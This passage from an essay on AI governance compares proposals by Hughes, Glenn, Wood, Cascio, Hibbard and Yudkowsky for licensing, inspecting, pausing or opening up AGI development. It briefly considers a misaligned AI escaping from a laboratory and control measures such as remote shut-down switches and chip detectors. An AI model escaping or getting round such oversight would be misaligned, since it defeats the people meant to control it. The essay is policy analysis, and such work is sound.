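Hughes conceded that so much surveillance raised "grave questions" about freedom, but answered that open societies are better at finding dangers. He thought the main threats would come from secret military research and groups hiding in closed regimes, rather than from publicly known science. In a liberal democracy, trade unions and campaign groups can notice a suspicious pattern of disease, investigate a laboratory and publicise what they find, whereas citizens of a dictatorship cannot organise in this way. Democracies can also tolerate independent technical advisers, such as the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised the US Congress until 1995.

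This is a good argument about a country's own laboratories. But a union cannot monitor another country's military programme, where Hughes located much of the danger. Oversight there would still depend on closed regimes admitting inspectors, which they refuse to do in his own examples.

Hughes's plan for reviewing papers also conflicts with his case for openness. Outsiders need to know what scientists are doing to catch a dangerous project, but under his plan officials would read the full papers and the public would see only edited versions. He could defend this by distinguishing a project's existence from its technical details. A government can announce that a laboratory is working on the 1918 virus, and under what safety rules, without publishing the genome. Unions and journalists could do much of their work with that information.

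The separation is harder to make for AI. To check a company's claim that its new model will stay under human control, an independent scientist must know how the company trained the model and may need access to the model itself. The same information would help a rival build a similar model. If officials remove it, they protect the public from imitators but also leave the public unable to check whether the officials judged the model correctly. Hughes thought that citizen groups and diligent regulators were often at a disadvantage against corporate and military power. He did not explain who would decide what to remove, or how a scientist could appeal.

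### Licences, state ownership and selective bans

At the Summit, Hughes went further on ownership. He suggested requiring a licence for an advanced expert system that is as dangerous as a car, just as people need a licence to drive. In his abstract, he applied the rule to minds in general, so a machine would need a licence for a dangerous capacity just as a human would. He reasoned that if only governments should own nuclear weapons, then perhaps only governments should own superintelligences above a certain level. He also thought there might be some technology that people should discuss banning, because delaying the Singularity might sometimes be better than dying in it.

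Hughes presented these proposals as thoughts for discussion. To show that governments already controlled dangerous software, he cited the Wassenaar Arrangement of 1996, under which 40 countries restrict trade in supercomputers, encryption software and other sensitive goods. He also liked the example of the Human Genome Project, which set aside 5 per cent of its funding to study ethical, legal and social questions. He imagined an international AI project doing the same.

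The ban can be partly reconciled with the chapter, because Hughes had argued against giving up whole fields of research, and a ban on one type of system would not affect the rest of AI. He would still have to address his own point about defence, since a state that obeyed the ban might face one that did not.

Hughes's abstract reserves the most dangerous capacities for "accountable democratic governance", but in the talk he referred to governments without that qualification. State ownership also needs this condition, because otherwise a dictatorship could own a superintelligence while a citizens' cooperative could not. But somebody would then have to decide which governments qualify, and the others are unlikely to accept the decision.

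### A training run under the scheme

Under Hughes's scheme, a company in a democracy that planned to train a model far more capable than any before it would have no clear duty to tell anyone at the planning stage. Church's rules for DNA machines could help fill this gap if governments applied them to the chips that AI companies use. Manufacturers would then have to register large orders and sell only to approved buyers. Hughes did not propose this, and the Wassenaar controls concern exports, so they would not affect a company buying chips in its own country.

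If the agency does learn of the project, its inspectors can visit and examine the company's records, security and staff vetting. The company also pays the safety tax. The inspectors can find out whether the laboratory is orderly, but they have no rule for deciding whether the training should go ahead.

Hughes raises the question of acceptable risk in a story about the first atomic test. Edward Teller had calculated that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. By Hughes's account, the physicist Arthur Compton advised that if the risk was three in a million or more, it would be better to lose the war to the Nazis. The scientists later showed that ignition was impossible. Hughes asks whether three in a million was the right limit, and how anyone can know when a project has passed it. He answers neither question, though the agency he proposed could hardly decide which projects to permit without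 answers.

Licences do not solve the problem either. Hughes would license dangerous capacities, but a company may not know which capacities its model has until after training. If a model can do harm during training, a licence for the finished product comes too late to prevent it.

If tests showed the finished model to be as dangerous as a nuclear weapon, the company would no longer be allowed to own it, and its government would presumably take over. Hughes did not say who would measure the danger or whether the company would be compensated. Other governments would probably see the model as a threat. The transnational agency would have to settle the matter, and its last resort would be military force against a state that might possess the most powerful AI in the world.

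The company would get clearer instructions if it wanted to publish its methods, since it would have to submit the paper for review. If a copy of the model escaped onto the internet, the virus trackers and their government partners would look for it and try to stop it.

### Emergent minds and deliberate projects

Hughes's scheme is most complete in dealing with an escaped AI because he was thinking mainly of minds that nobody had planned. He estimated that the computers on the internet were together already as complex as a human brain. If self-awareness emerges from complexity, as he thought it might, a self-willed intelligence could appear spontaneously. In his talk he doubted that people should be looking for a designed intelligence "in a box someplace". The networks that fight computer viruses would be a sensible place to watch for an undesigned one.

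The most capable AI systems have come instead from deliberate projects in the frontier developers' data centres, so facilities matter, at least for training. The inspections that Hughes borrowed from nuclear and biological arms control, but thought useless for AI, may suit AI better than the network monitoring he proposed in their place.

Hughes did not ignore deliberate projects altogether, since his licences would cover even an expert system with no will. Network monitoring also remains useful if a model gets out of a laboratory. But he wrote little in the chapter about what a company that openly set out to build AGI must prove before it starts.

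### Hughes's views since 2024

Hughes wrote the IEET's *The Technoprogressive Agenda After Fascism* after the US election of November 2024. In it he called the European Union's AI regulations "a good start". He wanted governments to also experiment with public ownership of the most powerful models, or to treat them as public utilities. He argued for stronger transnational institutions to address AI risk, bioweapons and nuclear weapons, but did not specify their powers.

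Public ownership resembles what Hughes suggested in 2007, but he now gives a different reason for it. Governments own nuclear weapons to keep them from everyone else, whereas a public utility exists to supply everyone. In a talk that the IEET (2026) summarised in its May Day newsletter, Hughes proposed "universal basic compute" to widen access to AI, and defended government by algorithm as "more fixable than biased human institutions". A state could restrict dangerous models and supply ordinary ones, but somebody would have to decide which models are dangerous, and a government that runs AI as a popular service would be tempted to be lenient.

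Hughes also lists AGI among the "moonshots" that public investment could speed up, along with reversing ageing and exploring space. A state that paid for AGI as a national project would be a poor judge of its safety. This makes the outside inspectors he proposed earlier more necessary, and it would help to know whether he still wants them.

Hughes has moved away from his emphasis on machines with a will of their own. According to the show notes for *Live from Cambridge* (Hughes and Eisikovits), a podcast recorded on 30 May 2026, he takes seriously the prospect of catastrophe from AI that lacks consciousness, or agency in any rich sense. A detector for self-willed software would miss such a system, but a licence based on a system's capabilities would cover it. This change therefore favours the proposals in his talk over the network monitoring in his chapter.

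### Glenn's proposals to the United Nations

Other futurists now have proposals for some of the gaps in Hughes's plan. Jerome Glenn heads the Millennium Project, an international futures research network. For his book *Global Governance of the Transition to Artificial General Intelligence* (Glenn, 2025), his team asked 55 AGI experts 22 questions. According to his slides, *AGI Governance and the United Nations* (Glenn, 2025), the book also assesses 40 possible regulations and five models of governance.

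Glenn also chaired an expert panel on AGI whose report came out in May 2025, according to The Millennium Project's *High-Level AGI Expert Panel makes recommendations for the United Nations* (2025). The Council of Presidents of the UN General Assembly, a body of former Assembly presidents, convened the panel. The futurist David Wood likened the Council to the British House of Lords in *Governance of the transition to AGI* (dw2, 2025). The panel could therefore advise governments but not bind them.

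In an essay written in January 2026, Glenn (2026) set out what he wants the General Assembly to consider:

- A global observatory would track progress towards AGI and give member states early warning.
- An international system would certify that an AGI is secure and under control.
- A UN framework convention would sort AGI into tiers of risk, with stricter treatment for higher tiers and red lines that developers must not cross.
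- A study would examine whether the United Nations could run an AGI agency, perhaps on the lines of the IAEA.

Glenn also wants national licensing systems in place before anyone releases AGI on the internet. The company in the example above would face more definite rules under this plan than under Hughes's. The observatory would watch for its project, the tiers would determine how much scrutiny the project received, and the company would need a certificate and a licence. But Glenn leaves the red lines for the convention to define, and a licensing deadline tied to release does little about harm during training.

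Glenn accepts the comparison with nuclear energy only up to a point, because uranium "cannot re-write its own atomic code" and is not smarter than its inspectors. AI might help with oversight. Mindplex's *UN General Assembly President Requested to Convene Special Session* describes an international study in which participants rated a system of humans and AI working together as the most likely to succeed. This raises Hughes's difficulty with the elephant again, because the regulators would first have to trust their own AI.

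Glenn asks for a study of whether to create an agency at all, while Hughes wanted one with military force behind it. Even a study may be ambitious. UN Geneva (2025) cited a UN finding that 118 countries belonged to none of the significant international initiatives on AI governance, and that only seven belonged to all of them. The United Nations now holds a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which will next meet in New York in May 2027, but the UN's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* describes it as a place for discussion and does not mention inspection.

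### Wood's case for a pause

Wood sits on the IEET's board and hosts the London Futurists podcast with Calum Chase. He helped to write the questions for Glenn's book and conducted some of the interviews, but he has since changed his mind about what should come first. In *The biggest blockages to successful governance of advanced AI* (dw2, 2025), he argued that the world should first pause the development of any new type of AI that could lead to self-improving AGI, until the global community is highly confident that any AGI would be beneficial. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which Scher, Abecassis and colleagues wrote for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (formerly the Singularity Institute), proposes a similar halt.

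Wood's proposed pause is temporary and leaves existing AI in use, unlike the relinquishment that Hughes had rejected. Hughes had worried that research could be hidden anywhere. Wood would enforce the pause by controlling bottlenecks, such as large clusters of AI chips and the few companies that provide unique services in making the most advanced chips. Independent auditors would check compliance, and systems would have tamper-proof remote shut-down controls. Governments could begin with simple agreements among a few countries and strengthen them later.

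Wood's ballpark estimate of the chance of a pause was about two thirds. One commenter put it at 1 per cent. Wood replied that no organisation is ungovernable if the public or political will is strong enough, and recalled how the fear of nuclear winter had changed attitudes in Washington and Moscow during the 1980s. Another reader asked how anyone could tell better AI from AGI, since developers might keep improving AI until it became AGI. Wood agreed that the line was hard to draw but thought people could work it out, and referred the reader to proposals by the campaign group Control AI.

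In *Design commitments for trustworthy technoprogressive governance* (dw2, 2026), Wood also argued that developers should provide clear evidence of safety at the design stage, because a dangerous technology, such as a misaligned AI, might escape during a test inside a supposedly secure laboratory. This requirement would give Hughes's inspectors a reason to block a training run before it started, though Wood does not say what evidence would be enough.

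Wood lists enforcement among his open questions because the most capable organisations may have strong incentives to ignore any rules. Hughes's answer in 2007 was a global movement powerful enough to force reluctant companies and states to act. In September 2026 the two men's organisations held a conference in London on building a technoprogressive coalition. The programme, London Futurists' *The Technoprogressive Opportunity*, included a talk by Hughes on strengthening the movement and another on a future international AI agency. According to the event page, 160 people attended.

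## How Cascio and Hibbard would open AGI development to the public

Hughes relied mainly on inspectors and officials, who would sometimes have to hide research from the public to control it. Jamais Cascio and Bill Hibbard wanted developers to open their work to everyone. Cascio is a futurist with a long connection to the IEET, which announced his return as a fellow in its second year (IEET, 2005) and still lists him on its *Senior Fellows* page.

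Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, was an ally but does not appear among the fellows in either place. He wrote for the institute's journal and spoke at a conference it co-sponsored, according to the IEET's *MP3s of all the talks from Human Rights for the 21st Century* (2007). In *The Reductionist Apocalypse*, a dated list of his writings, Hibbard recommends Hughes's plan for regulation. He also notes there that he became a research associate of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in December 2012, so he had ties to the Friendly AI camp as well.

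### Cascio's "Open Singularity"

Cascio spoke at the same Singularity Summit as Hughes in September 2007, and the IEET published the text of his talk. He began with video games, camera phones and Google Earth. He had recently helped to write four scenarios for such technologies: virtual worlds in which people spend most of their time, detailed digital models of the real world, information laid over what people see, and devices that record everything their owners do. Each would work better with intelligent software, and he thought each could lead in time to self-aware machines. Each could also become a dystopia if some people had far more access to information than others.

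Cascio argued that people would shape AGI because software carries its makers' choices and biases. Some are obvious, such as code that stops people copying music. Others are hidden, such as an operating system that favours its maker's own applications. Most are unconscious, because programmers build in whatever seems obviously right to them. Even when a computer evolves a program by trial and error, people have chosen the goal and the test of success. A machine that later rewrote itself would still have started from those choices.

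That is a fair description of how companies make AI now. Developers choose the text a chatbot learns from and the kinds of answers that training rewards, though they don't write its opinions line by line. In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024) tested 19 models from several parts of the world. They asked each model to describe 3,991 political figures in whichever of the six official UN languages it supported. They then showed the model its own description in a new conversation and asked how favourably the writer seemed to view the person.

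American models asked in English described Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists much more favorably than Chinese models asked in Chinese did. The Chinese models were more favorable to Chinese, Soviet and North Korean leaders. Both the language of the question and the company's home country affected the answers, so the text available in each language probably explains part of the difference. But Teuken, a German model that its makers designed to reflect European values, stood out for its progressive and pluralist answers in French and Spanish. A weakness of the method is that the models graded their own descriptions. The results also do not show that any company intended its model's views, though Cascio did not think a company had to intend them.

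He did not consider such bias bad in itself, since it gives people a chance to make AI serve them, but he worried that the public would not be able to see what the bias was. When the makers of a machine say that they have everyone's best interests in mind, their idea of those interests may be one that other people would reject. He told his audience that talk of Friendly AI would be meaningless if only "the few hundred of us in this room" decided what it meant. Bailey (2007), in *Will Super Smart Artificial Intelligences Keep Humans Around As Pets?*, put the attendance at about 600.

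Cascio's remedy was an "Open Singularity". At minimum, he wanted the discussion to reach well beyond a self-selected group of technologists and philosophers. AGI would change everybody's life, so he thought it would be profoundly unethical to build it without involving the public. He also thought it would be dangerous, because groups whose interests the builders had ignored might start conflicts. Developers would have to bring people in early, since democracy could not be a "bolt-on addition at the end". He admitted that he did not know how to do this, and said that people who believed in the Singularity should work on that problem at least as hard as on the Singularity itself.

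Cascio preferred to go much further and "open source" the Singularity by publishing the software and models, so that millions of people could look for flaws and help write the code. The IEET's notice of the talk, *Jamais Argues for an Open Source Singularity* (2007), reported only this stronger proposal. A company could meet his minimum demand by taking part in a debate while keeping all of its code secret. Open-source development would constrain the company more, but most citizens could not contribute to it directly.

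In his 2004 essay, Cascio suggested a role for people who cannot program. Tens of thousands of them were already lending their home computers to Folding@Home, a project that simulates how proteins fold, and he imagined a similar network analysing air samples for signs of a biological attack. This work is useful, but people who lend their computers have no say in what the project does.

As first steps towards openness, the essay also proposed that public institutions use open software, above all for electronic voting, and that taxpayer-funded research go into the public domain. Cascio also wanted to lift the restrictions governments had placed on academic publication after September 2001. This conflicts with Hughes's plan for reviewing papers, although both men wanted democratic control.

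### Hibbard on who sets a machine's values

Cascio said that the people who make machines shape them, and Hibbard had already asked which makers would matter. Hibbard's *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (2003) replied to the Singularity Institute's *Creating Friendly AI*, which had called government regulation unnecessary. *Creating Friendly AI* argued that the most advanced projects would attract the brightest researchers, who would be most able to make an AI Friendly. Hibbard thought the researchers would not be the ones to decide whether to do so.

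Hibbard expected the breakthroughs to come from individuals, many of whom would want AI to serve everyone. But wealthy organisations would get hold of their ideas, either because the research was public or because they had paid for it. Governments might seize the research and forbid its publication, as he said had happened with cryptography in the 1970s. The most powerful AIs would then run on these organisations' $5 billion computers rather than the $5,000 computers on researchers' desks. Corporations would give their AIs the aim of making profits, and governments would give theirs the aim of gaining political and military power.

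Hibbard concluded that only a strong public movement could force such organisations to design AI for the benefit of all humans. It would do this through government regulation, like the rules on cars, household chemicals and pollution, with an agency to monitor AI development and enforce the rules. Hughes held a similar view. Hibbard also objected that the Singularity Institute's guidelines used words such as "valid", "good" and "mistaken" without rigorous standards for them, so a company could define them to suit itself. His critique led to an email exchange with Yudkowsky and to a draft regulation, which Hibbard wrote at the institute's request.

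The argument probably understates researchers' influence. An organisation that needs scarce experts has to listen to them at least a little, and people who know how a system works can leave or warn others. Hibbard himself relied on this influence years later, when he wanted public opinion to make the best developers unwilling to work on secret projects.

*The Technology of Mind and a New Social Contract* (Hibbard 2008), which began as a talk at the 2007 conference, explained how the owners could become so powerful. Hibbard suggested measuring a mind's practical intelligence by the number of people it can know well, which for a human is about 200. Google already kept the search histories of hundreds of millions of people, and he expected its servers to learn to converse and to turn those histories into detailed models of each user's mind. A machine that knew billions of people could predict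 and influence economics and politics in detail.

Hibbard proposed allowing a mind to have much more than normal human intelligence only if it valued the long-term life satisfaction of all other intelligent minds. It would have to give more weight to unhappiness than to happiness, so that it could not justify oppressing a minority to please the majority. Like Hughes, whom he cited, Hibbard wanted AGI development to be regulated. He expected people to settle the terms through politics, and hoped for a movement like those for the environment and consumer safety.

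### Who owns the strongest AI now

Hibbard's 2003 prediction about ownership has held up well. Frontier developers train their models on equipment that no individual researcher could afford. He was also right that these organisations, not the scientists who publish the ideas, would set the machines' values. In *Prompt Governance?*, Neumann, Sargeant and Singh (2026) describe how model developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic typically set baseline rules that their business customers and users cannot override.

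It is less clear that the values are simply profit. The baseline rules include safety limits and bans on some kinds of content, but a company also has commercial reasons to adopt such limits, since harmful products lose customers and attract lawsuits. The rules therefore do not show whether a company would put safety or profit first if safety became expensive. Hibbard's forecast about Google was half right. Google did build a leading conversational AI, Gemini, but OpenAI and Anthropic, neither of which existed in 2007, became equally important.

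In March 2008 Hibbard made a more hopeful prediction in *Open Source AI*, a workshop paper for the first conference on artificial general intelligence. He argued that democratic governments controlled far more technological resources than any other institution, so in a soft takeoff they would have time to respond and would win the race with an open-source design. Instead, companies lead the race and keep their strongest models closed. Hibbard also expected advanced AI to appear first in a liberal democracy, and the success of the leading American companies has so far supported this, though Chinese companies compete with them.

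By 2016 Hibbard could see that open AI development was losing. In *Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, an article that accompanied a petition, he, Goertzel and colleagues conceded that closed development had much more money, computing power and staff. They took some comfort from OpenAI, a new, well-funded project that had started out leaning towards open-source software. But when Buyl and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-4o in 2024, they had to estimate its size from various sources.

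Cascio's preference has had some success. Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek have released models that anyone can download, run and modify. But the companies decide what models to build, what to train them on and which answers to reward before releasing them, so the public has no part in the choices that Cascio wanted it to share.

### Designers as humanity's agents

The main argument of *Open Source AI* would apply whoever won the race. People depend on experts who act for them, as legislators act for voters and managers for shareholders. Such experts may serve their own interests instead, so people insist on knowing what the experts decide and in what circumstances. Hibbard held that the designers of a superhuman AI, and the leaders who control the money and machines, act for all of humanity whether they like it or not. Because the law does not recognise this relationship, they may feel no duty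 to the public, and the stakes strongly tempt them to betray it. He wanted law and public opinion to recognise them as humanity's agents and to require an open-source design.

Information matters to shareholders and voters because they can act on it, by dismissing a manager or removing a legislator. The comparison is incomplete because humanity did not appoint the designers of AI and has no procedure for dismissing them. A law recognising the relationship would therefore need to give somebody, such as a court or a regulator, the power to act for the public.

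Hibbard's second argument was that openness would help people find mistakes. Yudkowsky hoped to find an AI design whose friendliness people could prove mathematically. The AI researcher Shane Legg had offered a proof that nobody can prove what an AI will achieve in the physical world. Yudkowsky replied that he only wanted to prove that the machine would keep its friendly intentions. Hibbard answered that an intention must exist in the physical world too, so the same limit applies. This is slightly overstated, since engineers could still prove something useful by assuming that the hardware works correctly, but his practical conclusion does not depend on it. He concluded that if there is no proof, as many intelligent people as possible should look for flaws, and if there is one, others should still check it, because published mathematics often contains errors.

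Hibbard released Vis5D, an open-source system for viewing data in three dimensions, in 1989. He found its users generous and helpful, while a proprietary system in his department produced mistrust. He called this evidence anecdotal. It shows that openness can improve cooperation among people who already want a program to work, but the developers of AGI would be rivals with a great deal of money at stake. Goertzel stayed closer to the technical side. *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness* (Goertzel and Pitt, 2012) suggests ways to make an open AGI more likely to be safe.

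### What citizens can do with code they cannot read

Very few people can check a program, and a modern AI model is harder to check than the software Cascio and Hibbard had in mind. Programmers can read the source code of Linux, the open-source operating system, and see what each part should do. A language model's behaviour depends on billions of numbers set during training, and experts understand only a little of what these numbers do. Publishing them lets outsiders run the model and experiment on it, but not read its goals from the numbers.

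Companies write instructions that tell a model how to behave, and anyone can read them. An American executive order on "woke AI" and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI both treat these instructions as something governments can examine. Neumann and colleagues reviewed 287 research papers to find out whether the instructions work well enough for this purpose, and found contradictory claims. Some studies report that stating values explicitly reduces unsafe answers. Others found that models remained unsafe for some uses despite clear safety directives, or followed the values their makers had trained into them more reliably than values that users wrote.

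Most companies also keep these instructions confidential, and those that publish them can change them quickly. An answer may reflect instructions from the model's maker, the business that built a product on it and the user, none of whom can see everything the others wrote. Neumann and colleagues warn of a "false sense of control". Citizens who read the published rules learn what the company says it wants, which helps them hold it to its word, but they don't learn what the model will do.

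Testing a system is often more informative than reading its code. Buyl and colleagues found political differences between closed models by asking them questions. But outsiders can test only the models they can use, and only for behaviour they think to look for. They cannot test a model that a company keeps for its own use unless somebody can require the company to give them access.

Hibbard expected experts to examine the designs for the public. He wrote that open designs would reassure the public that "they, and experts they trust" had a part in the decisions, and he named the US National Academies as the sort of body that should advise politicians. But he did not say who would choose or pay these experts, or what should happen when they disagree. Experts who can understand the most advanced systems often work for the companies that build them, or hope to. Independent experts can also have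 trouble being heard. Hibbard's list of his writings includes many letters and articles on AI that newspapers did not print, including one on transparency that *The New York Times* and *The Guardian* rejected in May 2023.

Hibbard later separated what an AI is for from how it works, which makes the citizen's task easier. In *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), he said he most feared an AI that subtly persuades people in conversation on behalf of advertisers or politicians. People can object to that without understanding the software, provided they know it is happening. Source code then has the narrower use of letting experts check whether a company is telling the truth about its purposes.

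His example was Volkswagen, which used secret software to make its diesel cars appear cleaner than they were. The case supports him on secrecy, but outsiders discovered the fraud by measuring exhaust rather than reading code. Researchers at West Virginia University tested cars on the road and found far more pollution than in laboratory tests. American regulators then pressed the company until it admitted the fraud, which they could do because the law set emission limits and let them refuse approval for new cars. Without a regulator, owners who learned the same facts could have sued or bought another make, but they could not have kept the cars off the market.

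Citizens who cannot read a model's code can still gain from openness if independent people have enough access to test the model, those people publish their findings, and a public body must respond. Hibbard also thought an informed public could prevent companies from dominating the officials who regulate them, which could easily happen because AI is so complicated. Hughes's inspectors would therefore need some of the openness that Cascio and Hibbard wanted.

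### The misuse objection

Open publication also helps people who want to cause harm. Cascio accepted this, but argued that determined groups obtain dangerous technology even under secrecy, and that openness adds millions of people who understand the technology and can defend against it. Computer viruses spread even when the public doesn't understand software, but open code lets many users find and fix the flaws. He also cited the international response to SARS, the respiratory disease that spread in 2003.

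His examples involve dangers that left people time to respond, but as Bostrom points out, an existential disaster allows no second trial. Openness could still help by exposing flaws before anyone ran the system. Whether it did more good than harm would depend on whether defenders found the flaws first and whether a defence existed.

In 2008, Hibbard wanted competent people with good intentions to compete to build AI before malicious or careless people did, and their AIs to then stop harmful ones. He thought nuclear weapons were a poor argument for secrecy because elites who hold them have a reason not to use them. War would destroy wealth and cost these elites their legitimacy, whereas an elite that used AI selfishly would become more powerful. This is a strong argument against trusting a secretive elite, but it does not show that outsiders who misuse published designs are less dangerous.

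In 2016 Hibbard argued that the first human-level AI would need computing resources that only a few institutions possess, so a secret project would be hard to hide even if it had the published designs. In *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency About the Purpose and Means* (2017), he added that governments could detect such systems by their use of processors, electricity and network capacity, and by their need to gather data from the world. Detection works best while a system is being trained. Running or modifying a finished model takes much less computing power, so detection offers little protection once a company has released a dangerous model.

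Openness also brings Hibbard back to government monitoring. Cascio doubted that monitoring would work because he thought no nation would risk falling behind its rivals, whatever a treaty said. The same fear would give a nation a reason to keep its designs secret. Hibbard acknowledged in 2017 that competitors would object to losing their advantage, but replied that the stakes for humanity outweighed their objection. He may be right, but a company or government that opened its work alone would still lose its advantage, so it would want a rule that its rivals also had to obey.

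## The Friendly AI reply that governments cannot judge AGI

A rule that binds every developer needs legislators to write it and officials to enforce it, and Yudkowsky thought neither could do the job. He believed as firmly as Hughes and Hibbard that AGI could kill everyone, and this made him more hostile to regulation because he expected a confident but mistaken law to make the disaster more likely.

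### Why Congress would write the wrong law

In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky predicted that any rules Congress adopted for AI would be "completely unworkable" because legislators would enforce whatever guidelines sounded most plausible to them, and he thought the plausible ones were wrong. Nearly every proposal he had heard would make some feature of an AI "unbreakable" or "nonremovable", like Isaac Asimov's fictional laws forbidding robots to harm people. Such proposals assume that a machine has a natural urge to dominate and that its designers must restrain it. Yudkowsky thought that evolution had given humans this urge and that a machine would not have it by default. He argued that if an AI stopped wanting to be Friendly, its designers had already failed, regardless of the safeguards they had built in.

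A law based on a wrong assumption could do harm. Yudkowsky wanted an AI to treat its programmers' moral statements as evidence that might be mistaken, so that it could correct their errors, and he wanted it to be able to rewrite itself. A legislator who imagined an AI trying to break free of its constraints would see both features as loopholes and forbid them. The law's absolute wording would also reassure everyone involved.

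Yudkowsky also saw no way to enforce the right theory, even if Congress somehow adopted it. Guidelines on nanotechnology recommended that any self-copying device encrypt its blueprint, so that a copying error would scramble it. An inspector can check for that fairly easily, but not for whether programmers fooled themselves about their own motives while teaching an AI right from wrong. Yudkowsky compared a Friendliness law to one requiring modular code, meaning code divided into self-contained parts. Such a law would force programmers who didn't understand the idea to write code that merely looked modular. He did not believe that anyone could write a law that a court could objectively verify and that would also guarantee a Friendly AI. A court could verify that an AI had a required off switch, but the switch would not guarantee Friendliness, while a requirement to make the AI benevolent would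 cover Friendliness but could not be objectively verified.

He was nearly as doubtful about a review board of eminent scientists. He conceded that the board could do some good without understanding the subject better than the average researcher, as long as at least one leading project was less competent than the board. But it would also impose its ideas on all the better projects, and he expected that to cause more trouble than it prevented. He saw no reason to think that a committee unable to solve the problem of building AI would solve the problem of making AI Friendly. He accepted that Congress might one day understand the theory, but he wanted to see that happen before anyone relied on it.

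His alternative was to fund Friendly AI research and persuade other projects to adopt its ideas. Each new supporter would help a little, whereas a campaign for a law achieves nothing until it has enough power to pass one. Informal pressure from people who understood the subject could achieve what funding and persuasion did not.

This plan relies on the leading projects being in good hands. Yudkowsky expected they would be, because he thought they would attract the brightest researchers, but he also gave a reason for doubt. As computers became faster, he wrote, building an AI would take less and less genius, while making one Friendly would take as much as before. Eventually "any good hacker" might be able to build an AI. He concluded that Friendly AI should arrive soon after AI became feasible, and that slowing it down would be a mistake. But his reasoning supports at least as well the conclusion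 that, if raw computing power can replace understanding, the leading project may be the one with the most machines, and the talent of its researchers would no longer be a safeguard.

### What is there to vote on?

Hibbard's critique, which called for a public movement and a monitoring agency, appeared on two mailing lists on 9 May 2003, and Yudkowsky answered the next day. Hibbard had warned against trusting the good intentions of individuals, and Yudkowsky extended the warning to the good intentions and competence of governments. He wrote that few people want to destroy the world, and that the danger was that somebody would do it by accident.

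He listed six assumptions he thought Hibbard was making and rejected them all. One was that an AI simply amplifies its users' goals. Another was that everybody's AI will improve at about the same rate, so no project gets a decisive lead. A third was that government workers can tell from a design whether it is safe. The last was that officials can understand the important choices in a design, and that the public's interest in those choices conflicts with the developers'. Otherwise, he wrote, "there's nothing worth voting on".

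Hibbard had imagined a corporation giving its AI the goal of profit. Yudkowsky replied that anyone who knew how to give a machine particular values could just as easily give it values that represented all of humanity, while anyone who didn't know how would get a machine that did something nobody had asked for. People who fought over an AI's values were therefore "simply fighting over who gets to commit suicide". On this view a vote cannot help, because voters would be choosing between outcomes that no developer yet knows how to produce.

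He also admitted that he could not write guidelines that would make a project safe unless its researchers already understood enough to write those guidelines themselves. This is the best form of his argument because it does not depend on officials being stupid or corrupt. If the person who has thought most about a problem cannot write rules that ensure safety, a legislature cannot ensure it by adopting his rules.

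Yudkowsky conceded that he was not worried about programs that could not rapidly improve themselves, a category that covers a great deal of AI, even if they had major social effects and belonged to powerful organisations. If such programs raised choices that officials could understand and voters disputed, he might "write it off as ordinary politics".

Hibbard replied on 11 May that government workers already regulate the design and operation of nuclear plants. He had never claimed that regulating AI would be simple, only that unsafe AI was "a sure thing" without regulation. The comparison does not answer Yudkowsky's main point, because physicists understand reactors well enough to tell inspectors what a safe one looks like. But Hibbard also mentioned that Americans, doubting the safety of nuclear power, had used politics to stop the building of new plants. They could do that without settling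 any engineering questions, because deciding not to build something takes much less knowledge than deciding which design is safe. Yudkowsky did not consider this possibility in his reply.

### How fast would it happen?

Ben Goertzel, the AGI researcher who had endorsed Yudkowsky's book, suggested on 23 May that the two men were really disagreeing about the speed of takeoff. He thought careful review and government regulation might work in a soft takeoff, and that much of what the Singularity Institute said was more relevant to a hard one. He expected a "semi-hard takeoff", which he did not find very reassuring.

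Hibbard accepted the point and explained why he expected years or even decades to pass between the first intelligent machines and the singularity. AI researchers had not worked out how to connect a machine's words and reasoning to experience, so that a machine reasoning about horses would know what they look, sound and smell like. Even after they did, he thought, a machine would need a lot of experience to make good judgements, as people do, and a more intelligent machine might need more. He also did not think the first intelligent machines would stay secret for long in a country with as many whistle-blowers as the United States. Once the public knew, he expected frightened voters to demand action and politicians to regulate AI, as they do nuclear power. He accepted that if the singularity came too fast for the public to react, regulation would be too late to matter.

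Takeoff speed determines how well officials have to judge AGI. In a soft takeoff, they can misjudge a weak system, see what goes wrong and write a better rule for the next one. In a hard takeoff, they must be right about the first system before anyone switches it on, which is the standard Yudkowsky held them to. The programmers would also get only one attempt and would have to meet the same standard, so a hard takeoff makes regulators less useful without making an unsupervised team more trustworthy.

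Hibbard answered the complaint that officials could not understand AI designs by pointing out that the government had employed the scientists of the Manhattan Project. He also wanted designers to have to prove to regulators that their work was safe. The first answer does not address Yudkowsky's objection that nobody, however clever, yet had the necessary theory. The burden of proof is a better answer, since an inspector can reject an unconvincing argument without being able to improve on it. But if Yudkowsky was right about the state of knowledge, an honest inspector would have to reject every project, and licensing would amount to a ban.

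### Hibbard's draft regulation

On the same day, Yudkowsky put to Hibbard a challenge that he said had defeated every advocate of AI regulation so far. He asked for one specific rule, detailed enough to enforce, that would improve the chances of a safe singularity if a government tried to enforce it. Hibbard replied on 29 May. He admitted that he had no practical experience of politics or law enforcement and that professionals would need to refine his ideas. His draft had these elements:

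- Any artefact that learns, and that can reach a speed of N mathematical operations per second, must start out with human happiness as its sole "reinforcement value", the thing its training rewards.
- "Learning" means that the system's responses to inputs change over time.
- An algorithm would measure happiness from people's faces, voices and body language, after experts in human behaviour had trained it to recognise the signs.
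- N would be high enough to permit ordinary computing and low enough to exclude anything much more intelligent than a human. Hibbard guessed 10^15, or a thousand trillion.
- Harmless learning programs that needed more power could get individual exemptions, subject to inspection.

Hibbard offered two ways to enforce this. The strict one would allow only a government project modelled on the Manhattan Project to develop such machines, and the US National Academies would oversee a review of every design. Manufacturers would build a detector into each powerful chip, which would stop working if it was in a large cluster devoted to a single problem and had no inspection certificate. Hibbard adapted this from a copyright protection scheme that he opposed. The police would recruit informers, since ambitious projects involve many people and some of them quarrel. Treaties would create an international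 inspectorate like the IAEA. Under the looser version, private projects could also obtain licences, with inspectors working inside their design teams.

He listed several ways the plan might fail. Someone might reach human-level intelligence with a ten-thousandth of the computing power he had allowed. A dictator might buy a million game consoles and hire some AI designers. The number is also out of date, since a single high-end AI chip can now perform roughly 10^15 simple operations per second.
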